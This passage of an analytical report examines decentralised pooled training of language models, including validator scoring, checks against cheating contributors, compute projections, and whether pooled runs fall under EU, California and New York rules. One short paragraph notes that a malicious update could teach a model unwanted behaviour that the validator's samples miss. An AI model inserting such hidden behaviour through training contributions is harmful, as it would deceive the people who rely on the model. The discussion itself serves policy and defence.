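Covenant AI used a different approach called Gauntlet, which scores the effect of an update instead of repeating the work. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had already tried it on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, paying contributors in tokens (*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, 2025). In Covenant-72B, Gauntlet worked as follows.

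1. Each peer trains on its assigned text and uploads its update to online storage.
2. A validator, the program that referees the run, quickly checks whether each peer is active and working from the current version of the model.
3. For some of the peers, the validator applies the update to the model and measures how much it reduces prediction error on small batches of text.
4. It makes this measurement both on the peer's assigned text and on other text. An honest update should help more with the text the peer trained on. If it helps more with the other text, the peer gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work.
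5. The results feed into a long-term rating for each peer, which smooths out lucky and unlucky rounds. The validator selects the best updates, and every peer downloads and averages them.

The software also scales each update relative to the median update size before averaging, so no peer can dominate the result with a very large update.

Scoring an update takes much less computation than repeating the work. A peer trained on 11.8 million tokens to produce its update, while the validator only made predictions on small samples. But the validator needs a machine that can hold the whole model, and its score is a statistical estimate, whereas a mining pool can check work with near-certainty. The run also discarded many updates. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the validator used 16.9, partly because it rejected poor updates and partly because Covenant AI kept spare peers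 ready to replace any that left.

### Sabotage in mining and in training

Block withholding, in which a pool member discards the full blocks it finds, is hard to tell from bad luck because a small miner would hardly ever find a block anyway. A useless training update is easier to detect because the validator can check whether it improves the model.

A harmful update can do more lasting damage than a withheld block, because later training builds on it. If the validator accepts one, all the contributors inherit it, and the coordinator may have to return to an older copy of the model and lose the work done since. An update might also improve predictions on ordinary text while teaching the model unwanted behaviour that the validator's samples do not reveal.

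Researchers have designed ways of averaging updates that limit the influence of malicious participants. Long describes one with a mathematical guarantee that holds when up to about 9% of nodes are malicious, but notes that attackers have defeated other methods in practice. He also says the methods with low overhead do not extend to models split across machines. Gauntlet can test an update because each peer trains the whole model, which requires data-centre hardware. Splitting the model lets owners of ordinary graphics cards take part, but makes their work harder to check, because the effect of one machine's work depends on all the others in the chain.

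Epoch AI expects developers to overcome the problems of trust and coordination. Covenant-72B supports that view, because Gauntlet coped with the strangers who joined the run. But Covenant-72B is weaker evidence that developers could protect a run large enough to attract determined saboteurs.

### Checking an answer

Reinforcement learning is easier to check. *INTELLECT-2* trained a model with 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Strangers' machines only wrote answers, and a cluster trusted by Prime Intellect updated the model. Writing answers took most of the run's computing, and the company could verify that work.

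Contributors could cheat by writing their answers with a smaller model that cost less to run. To detect this, each machine recorded a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens, which slowed it by about 1%. A validator then ran the finished answer through the correct model and compared the fingerprints, allowing for small differences between machines. A model has to write an answer one token at a time but can read a finished one all at once, so checking was up to 100 times faster than writing. The validator saved more time by checking only a random sample.

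Further tests guarded against other kinds of cheating. Contributors might stop early to save computing, so an answer had to reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model was reasonably likely to stop. A cheat might generate answers with a small model and take the fingerprints from the correct one, so the validator checked for words that the correct model would have been unlikely to choose. The software assigned questions by a fixed formula so that contributors couldn't pick easy ones. If an answer file failed, the contributor lost money and its place in the run.

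This is the closest training has come to the proof of work used in mining. But a hundredfold saving is tiny compared with a pool operator's, since one hash can verify a share that took two quadrillion guesses. The method also depends on a trusted party to run the validators and do the training. Prime Intellect used its servers to invite contributors, assign their tasks and distribute each new version of the model. The company chose not to let contributors pass versions to one another, partly because that would have exposed their internet addresses to strangers.

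Prime Intellect says that consumer graphics cards can generate answers, though a contributor needs enough of them to hold a 62-gigabyte model. The contributor also needs a fast connection. Downloading the model at 100 megabits a second would take 83 minutes, while the training cluster finished a step in about 22 minutes during the shorter of the two main experiments. Answers from an outdated version of the model would usually have been wasted.

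### Who was in charge of Covenant-72B

Covenant AI coordinated the Covenant72B run. It designed the model, chose and prepared the text, and wrote the rules for selecting updates. It lengthened the training schedule when participation fell, and changed a setting for the whole run when progress stalled near the end. It then fine-tuned the finished model without the contributors. TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* described the run as having "no single owner, and no gatekeeping". That is fair only as a description of how people joined, since anyone with the right hardware could register.

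Covenant AI thus had more control than the operator of a mining pool, who cannot choose what the miners produce. Covenant AI also depended on Bittensor, where three people jointly approved changes to the network's software. The two organisations fell out in April 2026.

Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced on 9 April that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that he accused Steeves of secretly controlling the network and cutting off token payments to Covenant AI's subnets. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours. Covenant AI also sold tokens worth about $10.2 million, according to Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*.

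Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of his holdings in the company's subnets because they weren't running, and that this affected payments only as any other investor's sale would. He did not answer the broader charge that he controlled the three-person group.

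A dispute between two identifiable people ended Covenant AI's work on the network. The contributors still had their machines, but they did not go on to train a successor to Covenant-72B by themselves. Four days later Steeves had rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*, and he promised a model with a trillion parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just over California's limit.

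### Pooled runs since

The rebuilt subnet's first major model was far smaller and came from a contest rather than the same kind of pooled run. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the contest, which ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Participants separately tried to improve the current best model, which has 8.6 billion parameters, and a challenger replaced it only by predicting the same test passages measurably better. Challengers won 203 of these 2,163 duels. The contest is easy to judge because the referee only has to compare two finished models, but it doesn't combine participants' computing power. Each participant works on a whole model, and most of the work goes to waste.

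Even so, Teutonic-I beat Covenant-72B on 10 of the 11 tests its developers list, with less than an eighth as many parameters. The developers do not identify the training data or say whether anyone checked it for test questions, so the margin may overstate Teutonic-I's advantage.

Macrocosmos, the company behind IOTA, trained Orion-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B has. TAO Daily calls the run the largest decentralised one ever announced. The model was split across 48 A100s, an older type of data-centre processor, in five American data centres. A participant needed only one A100, at about $1.25 an hour, so joining cost much less than it did for Covenant-72B.

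However, Orion-100B used less compute. Its 48 A100s, at their rated maximum of 312 trillion operations a second each, would need just over a year to match Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Covenant AI published its results only in March 2026. Covenant-72B therefore still appears to be the largest pooled run by training compute, which is what the thresholds measure.

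## How much compute small owners could assemble

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A successor would need about 21 times as much compute to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about 208 times as much to reach California's threshold. Small owners could supply that much only if they had enough suitable machines and some reason to commit them for months.

### Machines for a hundred-day run

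To reach 10^25 FLOP in a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds), the machines must together perform 1.16 × 10^18 useful operations a second. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time requires ten times that speed.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's maximum speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Using 16-bit numbers, as many training runs do, halves the speed. Chips in a real run also spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch AI assumes that they achieve 30% of their maximum. In 100 days, one H100 therefore contributes

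0.30 × 990 × 10^12 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

On this basis, a pool needs about 3,900 H100s to reach the EU's limit and 39,000 to reach California's. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve both figures.

The table repeats the calculation for two other machines. One is the server with eight B200s that each Covenant-72B contributor needed, at the speed it achieved in that run. The other is the RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, again at 30% of its maximum speed, which Nvidia rates at about 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

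| Machine | FLOP in 100 days | Number needed for 10^25 | Number needed for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.6 × 10^21 | 3,900 | 39,000 |
| Server with eight B200s | 3.5 × 10^22 | 290 | 2,900 |
| RTX 4090, running all day | 4.3 × 10^20 | 23,000 | 230,000 |
| RTX 4090, running eight hours a day | 1.4 × 10^20 | 70,000 | 700,000 |

Only the B200 row includes time lost to network communication. If H100s spent 83% of their time computing, as INTELLECT-1's did across three continents, the pool would need 4,700 or 47,000 of them. Averaging many copies of the model lowers its quality, but this does not change these numbers, because the thresholds are based on the number of operations.

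Pluralis-8B provides a check on the figures for gaming cards. Its 330 nodes performed 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in 40 days. A pool would have to work about 130 times as fast to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and 1,300 times as fast to reach 10^26. If speed rises in proportion to the number of nodes, that would take roughly 43,000 nodes for 10^25 and 430,000 for 10^26. These counts are nearly twice the table's figures for cards that run all day, but they are probably more realistic, since Pluralis's contributors kept joining and leaving.

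Gaming cards are attractive because their owners have already paid for them. A card drawing 450 watts would use about $160 of electricity in 100 days at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity for 230,000 cards would cost $38 million, while renting servers like Covenant-72B's for the same run would cost about $340 million. The advantage of servers is that far fewer are needed, and a few hundred would be enough to reach the EU's limit. But their owners are unlikely to be hobbyists, because AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

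These counts are based only on computing speed. A model of the size usually trained with 10^25 FLOP would not fit in the memory of one B200 server, so each copy would have to be split across several.

### The world's AI chips

The world has many times more AI chips than a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the global stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts every type of AI chip into H100s by its maximum 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, which would bring the stock to about 40 million by late 2026. The run would occupy about 0.1% of that larger stock for 100 days. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips, so the stock excludes gaming cards, but it includes some chips that buyers have not yet installed.

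Few of these chips belong to small owners. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29%, about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, includes chips owned by specialist cloud companies, xAI and large Chinese customers. A pool would need slightly under 1% of this remaining compute to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

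A significant fraction of the world's AI chips now seems less likely to sit idle for long periods than when Epoch AI suggested the possibility in 2025. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI-generated text was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In a shortage, an owner with a spare H100 can usually rent it out, so a pool has to offer at least as much as other customers do.

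Older chips are cheaper to rent but also slower. Macrocosmos's Orion-100B ran on A100s at $1.25 an hour each, and Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that the hardware costs a fraction of what a data centre's does. The lower price mostly makes it cheaper to join a training run. The chips averaged 30.8% of their maximum speed while training, and trained for 81.8% of the time. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $440 million, 30% more than on Covenant-72B's servers.

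Cruz hopes to cut the cost by renting machines that providers can reclaim at short notice, which cost up to 90% less. The full 90% discount would reduce the bill to $44 million. But the run would need almost 150,000 A100s for 100 days, and a customer that large would soon use up the spare capacity that makes the discount possible.

Macrocosmos has not yet come near such a scale. It stopped training Orion-100B after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total. Cruz lists admitting strangers' machines as a later step, so the run tested the software more than anyone's willingness to pool computing power.

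### Folding@home

The best evidence of how much computing power volunteers will lend is Folding@home, the protein-simulation project that Ball mentioned. It peaked in spring 2020, when people joined to help research on the new coronavirus. Epoch AI gives the peak speed as 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Running at that speed for 100 days would total 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's.

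This is a generous forecast for training because it assumes that volunteers would sustain their peak for the whole period, whereas enthusiasm for an emergency tends to fade. It also assumes that their machines would be as productive in training. Folding@home sends each computer a separate piece of simulation, so its peak included many machines with too little memory or bandwidth to help train a large model.

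But hardware has improved since 2020. About 49,000 RTX 4090s, running at 30% of their maximum, would match Folding@home's peak that year. The same number of volunteers with today's cards could therefore do considerably more, if a training project could attract them. A language model may appeal to volunteers less than medical research did during a pandemic, particularly when companies already offer better models for free.

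### What Bitcoin's investment could buy

Epoch AI's third comparison is with the money invested in Bitcoin mining, which it estimated from the costs of one mining company, IREN. IREN spent about $30 million on machines and infrastructure for every 10^18 guesses a second. The whole network made about 943 × 10^18 guesses a second, which implies an investment of nearly $30 billion. At the hash rate of late November 2026, the same method gives about $31 billion.

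For that sum, Epoch AI estimates, a buyer could build an AI data centre that draws about a gigawatt and trains a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 30 times California's limit. The existing mining chips could not be used for training, because their circuits compute only Bitcoin's hash function and cannot do the multiplications and additions that training requires. The comparison therefore shows how much money a decentralised network has attracted, but not what machines a training pool could borrow.

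Bitcoin also has far more money to pay its miners. At November's price, they together receive almost $10 billion a year in new coins and fees, more than three times the value of all Bittensor's tokens in December 2025. To draw investment on Bitcoin's scale, a training pool would need a far larger source of income than any such pool has had.

By IREN's figures, about $19 million of each $30 million invested goes on mining chips, and the remaining $11 million goes on buildings and power supply, which an AI company might want. If every miner's machines were as efficient as IREN's, the Bitcoin network would draw about 15.6 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, draws 1.1 gigawatts and has the computing power of 700,000 H100s. Bitcoin's power supply could in principle run fourteen such sites, though its owners' money would pay for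 less than one.

Large miners have begun to sell that advantage. In November 2025, IREN agreed to supply Microsoft with AI computing for about $9.7 billion over five years. The same month, another miner, Bitfarms, said it would wind down its mining during 2026 and 2027 and convert its sites to AI computing. In November 2026, Bitcoin's hash rate was only about a tenth higher than the figure Epoch AI had used in its calculation a year earlier, while the world's AI computing capacity had more than doubled.

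AI computing attracts Bitcoin miners because it earns much more per kilowatt-hour. A mining machine as efficient as IREN's brings in about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. An A100 rented at $1.25 an hour brings in about $1.56, if the chip draws 400 watts and the rest of the data centre uses the same amount again. Much of the difference goes to pay for the chips. The building also costs more, about $12 million per megawatt compared with $750,000 for a mine, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* and IREN's accounts. But a miner already has a grid connection, and a new one for 200 megawatts or more can take over four and a half years.

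Bitcoin miners, who know the most about pooling and own the sites and power that AI needs, have mainly chosen to serve single large customers. Microsoft can sign a long contract that lets a miner borrow money for construction, and no training pool has offered anything similar. When a mine becomes an AI data centre, its computing capacity usually goes to a company large enough to be a reportable party itself.

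### How fast pooled runs are growing

Pooled training runs started small but have grown quickly. Epoch AI found that their compute had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs overall has grown about fivefold a year over the same period.

One figure in Epoch AI's account makes pools seem closer to the thresholds than they are. It put the effective speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s in December 2025. At that speed, Covenant-72B would have taken six days, and 10^25 FLOP about four months. The run actually took about three months. Lidin and colleagues report enough about each round to calculate a more accurate speed. A contributor processed 11.8 million tokens, which requires 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP, in 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. With 16.9 contributors on average,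 the network's speed was

16.9 × 5.1 × 10^18 / 1,270 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s,

about a thirteenth of Epoch AI's figure.

Epoch AI's number is most likely the hardware's theoretical maximum speed. A B200 can perform up to 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. An average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and their 195 chips would have a combined maximum of 8.8 × 10^17. Epoch AI's other conclusions fit the lower speed better. It says that matching Folding@home would mean expanding today's largest training networks about 30-fold, which implies a current speed of about 8 × 10^16.

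Growth also looks less steady over shorter periods. The record for a pooled run rose eightfold in the roughly 15 months between INTELLECT-1's completion in late 2024 and the publication of Covenant AI's results in March 2026. That is roughly fivefold a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a pooled run of about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, but the best-known projects since Covenant-72B have been much smaller.

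The table shows when a pooled run would reach each threshold if the record for pooled training compute grew from Covenant-72B's total at each of three rates. The slowest is the rate at which the world's AI computing capacity grew over the past year. The record would grow at that rate if pools kept their present share of the capacity.

| Growth per year | Reaches 10^25 FLOP | Reaches 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
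| 20-fold, the trend since 2020 | spring 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 5-fold, the pace from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B | early 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 2.6-fold, the growth of all AI computing capacity | mid-2029 | late 2031 |

The middle row seems the most reasonable guess, but two runs are weak evidence of a trend. All three estimates could be wrong if one wealthy sponsor stepped in, or if Steeves trained the trillion-parameter model he has promised. TAO Daily quotes him comparing it with the 72 billion parameters that Covenant AI had taken "the life of the entire subnet" to reach. With the computing power of Covenant-72B's contributors, training his model would take more than fifty years, so he would first have to recruit hundreds of times as much.

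### Passing a fixed limit and catching the frontier

Epoch AI concludes that pooled runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, in large part because the frontier is growing too. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times the compute used for Covenant-72B. If pools grow 20-fold a year and the frontier grows fivefold, the gap shrinks fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculated that closing it would take about five and a half years, until 2031.

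Epoch AI doubts that pools can keep growing 20-fold a year for so long. Comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin suggest that pools could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as in 2025, which Epoch AI says would allow three to six more years of rapid growth. That appears too long. At 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes only 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. Three to six years fits growth of fourfold a year, which is how fast pools gain on the frontier, not how fast they grow. If the ceiling is real, pools would reach it sooner than Epoch AI says, while the frontier was still far ahead.

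The richest developers are also unlikely to join a pool. They can afford data centres, which train more efficiently, and if they run short of power in one place they can connect several of their own sites. Epoch AI worked out a plan for one company with 23 sites across the eastern United States and 10 gigawatts of power. Linking the sites with 4,800 kilometres of private fibre-optic cable would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings. The company could then perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which is 500 times California's limit.

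Meanwhile, the largest AI data centre has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The New Carlisle data centre's 700,000 H100-equivalents, running at 30% of their maximum 16-bit speed, would perform 10^26 FLOP in less than six days.

Nobody outside the companies knows precisely how far ahead the frontier now is. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that almost none of the past year's leading models has a rough public estimate of its training compute, and that existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. If the compute used in the largest training runs has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as Covenant-72B.

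A pool can pass a threshold without catching up to the frontier, because thresholds stay fixed until someone amends them. Grok 4's training compute was already 50 times the EU's threshold. On the fastest of the three trends, a pool would reach California's threshold at the end of 2027, when frontier training runs would use about 250 times that much compute. The third premise is therefore false of every pooled run so far, but it could well become true within a few years, first in the EU.

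A pooled model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would count as a frontier model in California, even though it would lag far behind the most capable models. It could still be more capable than the models lawmakers had in mind when they chose the number, because better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. Epoch AI expects a sixfold efficiency loss in a pool of 10,000 nodes. By the end of 2027, better algorithms would roughly make up for that loss, compared with a data-centre run of the same size in mid-2025 or early 2026.

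## Who must report a run that many people own

The EU's compute-threshold duties apply to whoever develops a model and supplies it there. California's apply to whoever trains a model or starts the training, and New York's will do the same from January 2027. None of these duties depends on who owns the chips, so a pool with ten thousand owners escapes regulation only if nobody in it fits the definitions, or if whoever does has almost no obligations.

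### The provider in EU law

The AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The amendments of July 2026 did not change this definition, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They did expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

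Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give examples such as uploading the model to a public repository, selling access to it or building it into a phone app. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights in the EU. This applies wherever the provider is based.

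The guidelines also explain who the provider is when several parties are involved. If one company pays another to build a model and then releases it, the first company is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's owner. The example closest to a pooled run is a model that various individuals or organisations develop for a collaborative or consortium. There, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". The Commission will decide case by case whether the consortium itself is the provider instead.

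On this reading, contributors who train someone else's model on text assigned to them are not providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

An EU data protection ruling supports the focus on coordinators. Data protection law defines who answers for personal data using nearly the same list of persons and bodies as the AI Act's definition of a provider. In a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, the Court of Justice held that the community shared responsibility with its members for notes they took while preaching door to door. The community had organised and encouraged the preaching, and the court did not require proof that it had access to the notes. By analogy, a coordinator could answer for a training run without access to the contributors' machines. But data protection law expressly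 lets several parties share responsibility, and the AI Act's definition of a provider does not.

The definition also leaves some runs out. The Act does not apply to research and development before a model's release, or to models that serve only scientific research. If a pool trained an enormous model and never supplied it in the EU, the model would have no provider. If a pool outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model there, and a company still builds the model into a product for the European market, that company is the provider under the guidelines, even though it had no part in the training.

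### Whose operations count

Under the guidelines, if a developer makes a model by merging or averaging several sets of parameters, the compute used to produce all of them counts towards the total. This covers DiLoCo and its variants, so a pool could not escape the limit by arguing that each contributor trained a separate copy of the model and that no copy reached it.

How to count rejected work is less clear. The validator in the Covenant-72B run left out nearly a third of the updates it received. Counting them would raise the run's total from 4.8 × 10^23 to about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which crosses no threshold. But a similar pool with 7 × 10^24 FLOP of accepted updates would reach 10^25 if the rejected ones counted too. Under the guidelines' general rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities counts, which suggests leaving out updates that never entered the model. Yet when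 a developer generates a hundred training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all hundred counts under the guidelines.

An exception to that rule for generated examples could favour open pools, because developers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. If the Commission treated the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as generated data, the coordinator of a run like INTELLECT-2 could publish them all and exclude four-fifths of the run's compute from the count.

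Separate groups could also train a model one after another. Suppose one pool trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it, and an unconnected group then trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's limit for systemic risk. Under the guidelines, however, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only by using more than a third of the original compute, and the second group used 28%. The original pool can reply that it didn't do the extra training and that nobody did it on the pool's behalf. It is therefore unclear whether either group has to report the model.

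This gap is narrower than it looks. The one-third rule is only an indication, and the final test is whether the modification significantly changed the model. Groups that planned the relay together would look like a single collaborative with a coordinator. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk whatever its compute, although it would still need a provider to carry out the duties.

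### Covenant-72B under the EU's rules

Covenant-72B probably counts as a general-purpose model, since it generates text and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Its provider is most likely Covenant AI, which directed the training and gave the model its name. Lidin and colleagues released the finished model and earlier versions under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Two of the paper's nine authors work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Even if the Commission therefore saw the run as a joint project, the coordinator would usually be the provider under the guidelines.

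Covenant AI could object that it gave the model away and so was not engaged in commercial activity. The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, for the meaning of that term, and it says that occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists are normally not commercial. A company whose project earned tokens would find this argument hard to make, but a pool of unpaid volunteers would have a much better case.

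Covenant AI probably qualifies for the Act's open-source exemptions. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the provider of an open model may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. To qualify, the provider must make the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use public, and must not charge for access. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

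How a pool pays its contributors can affect whether these exemptions apply. Covenant AI's contributors earned tokens for training, and anyone can use the model without holding tokens. Under Alexander Long's proposed scheme, users would instead have to buy or borrow credentials from the contributors. A model offered this way would not be free to use, so its provider would have the full set of duties.

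The exemptions do not apply when a model poses a systemic risk. If Covenant AI planned a successor above 10^25 FLOP, it would have to estimate the compute before training began and notify the Commission. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% in the estimate.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers and order a model's recall from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million, even if the provider has no turnover. For a pool that earns nothing, this fine is the biggest difference between the EU's law and those of the two American states.

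### The developer in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers. The text published by AGORA defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The word "initiated" covers someone who starts a run on other people's machines, such as those in a pool. Unlike the EU's definition, California's does not depend on whether anyone releases the model.

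The second part of the definition, which is harder to apply to pools, requires that the person has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. An ordinary contributor hasn't used that much. Even a server like those in the Covenant-72B run would perform only about a three-thousandth of that total in a hundred days. A coordinator uses the whole amount in the sense that a company uses computers it rents from a cloud provider. But someone who only published the software could argue that the contributors used the computing power, and that none of them used enough.

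The two states also differ on who counts as a person. SB 53's chapter on frontier models doesn't define the word. Its wording implies that one person can control another, so the word must include companies, but the chapter leaves unclear whether it includes an informal group. New York's amended RAISE Act defines the word broadly, including individuals, partnerships, associations, committees and any other "group of persons acting in concert", according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A pool with no legal form is therefore easier to bring under New York's law.

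New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *The RAISE Act*). A run with thousands of contributors would probably meet this condition, since training on even one machine in Brooklyn arguably counts as developing the model partly in New York.

Identifying the developer achieves little if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was $500 million or less, because its duties are then much lighter. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above that amount, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments.

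| Duty | Developer with up to $500 million in revenue | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | yes | yes |
| Report serious safety incidents | yes, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | same |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | yes | yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | no | yes |
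| File a statement of ownership and contacts | no | New York only |
| Pay penalties under the Act's main penalty clause | no | up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York |

The basic facts include a contact address, the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Neither law requires a developer to tell the state when a training run passes 10^26 operations. If a pool's coordinator had little revenue and no safety incidents, the laws would require nothing of it until it released the model, and then only that it publish a short web page.

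The pool would also face no penalty under either Act's main penalty clause if it failed to publish that page, because both clauses cover only large developers. California's attorney general might try to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices, but would have to show that the pool was a business. New York's law has another penalty, of $1,000 a day, for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without the required statement of ownership. The amendment doesn't define a large frontier model, and it requires the statement only from large developers, so this penalty probably doesn't apply to small developers either.

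A pool with a rich backer is not always a large developer. The revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls it, anyone it controls and anyone under the same control. If a technology company with billions in revenue controlled the coordinator, the pool would count as large. A company that only lent machines would not be an affiliate. Donations might not count as revenue, even if they covered the whole cost of the run.

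The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have been harder for such a pool to escape. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former level. A pool can assemble a great deal of compute without any revenue, so the change helps pools more than it helps an ordinary company that spends heavily on training.

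### Three hypothetical pools

Three hypothetical pools each train a language model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on machines belonging to thousands of owners. Each pool has contributors in the EU, California and New York, and offers the finished model as a free download. The pools differ only in how they are organised.

| Pool | Likely provider in the EU | Likely developer in California and New York | Weakest point |
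|---|---|---|---|
| A company recruits contributors and releases the model | the company | the company | low revenue leaves few duties and almost no penalties in the two states |
| A foundation publishes the protocol and token holders vote on the run | the foundation if it releases the model, otherwise perhaps the token holders as a body | the token holders as a group, perhaps with the foundation | each can say that the other made the decisions |
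| Software runs with no continuing organiser | perhaps nobody | whoever launched the run, if anyone | nobody may be able to carry out the duties |

When a company starts the run, chooses the model and data, and puts its name on the result, it is the provider in the EU and the frontier developer in both states, no matter who owns the machines. Covenant AI, Prime Intellect and Pluralis have all run pools of roughly this kind.

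In the foundation's case, several parties share the decisions that one company would make. The foundation writes the software but can say that it never started a run. The token holders choose a model and vote to begin, but each can say that their own vote didn't decide the outcome. The contributors do the computing without choosing what to compute. In the EU, the provider is most likely the party that releases the model under its own name, and that party is usually easy to identify. If the release bears only the project's name, the Commission could treat the whole project as an "other body". In New York, token holders who vote to train a particular model look very much like a group acting in concert.

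Even insiders can disagree about who controls such a network, as Covenant AI and Jacob Steeves did over Bittensor. A regulator wouldn't need to settle that dispute to identify the developer of Covenant-72B, because Covenant AI directed the training run. The dispute would matter if the network's token holders had chosen the model.

### Token holders in court

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members vote on decisions, usually in proportion to the tokens they hold. Many DAOs have no legal form of their own. American courts have already considered whether token holders can avoid legal responsibility by not forming a company.

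The best-known case is *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*. A company called bZeroX ran a trading platform and in 2021 handed control of it to a DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading in the United States, alleged that the founders hoped this would put the platform beyond the reach of regulators. It sued the DAO in September 2022 and delivered the court papers through a chat box on the platform's website and a post on its discussion forum. A federal court in California accepted this method of delivery and ruled that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. In June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website, and banned it from trading.

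The founders' plan therefore failed, at least in the court's ruling. The court did not need a list of members to decide that the DAO existed and had broken the law. But the DAO never came to court to defend itself, so the court ruled on the main charges without hearing its arguments.

Two other Californian cases treated DAOs as possible partnerships, which puts individual members at greater risk. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they don't intend to, and each partner is personally liable for its debts. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), customers who had lost money in a theft sued the organisation that later became Ooki DAO. The court ruled that the customers had plausibly alleged that its token holders were partners. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a court ruled the same way about Lido, which pools its customers' cryptocurrency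 to earn rewards.

In the Lido case, the court allowed the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly to continue because the complaint plausibly described them as taking part in running the DAO. It dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint didn't show enough involvement. The Lido and Sarcuni rulings both came early in the cases, when a court assumes the plaintiff's account of the facts is true.

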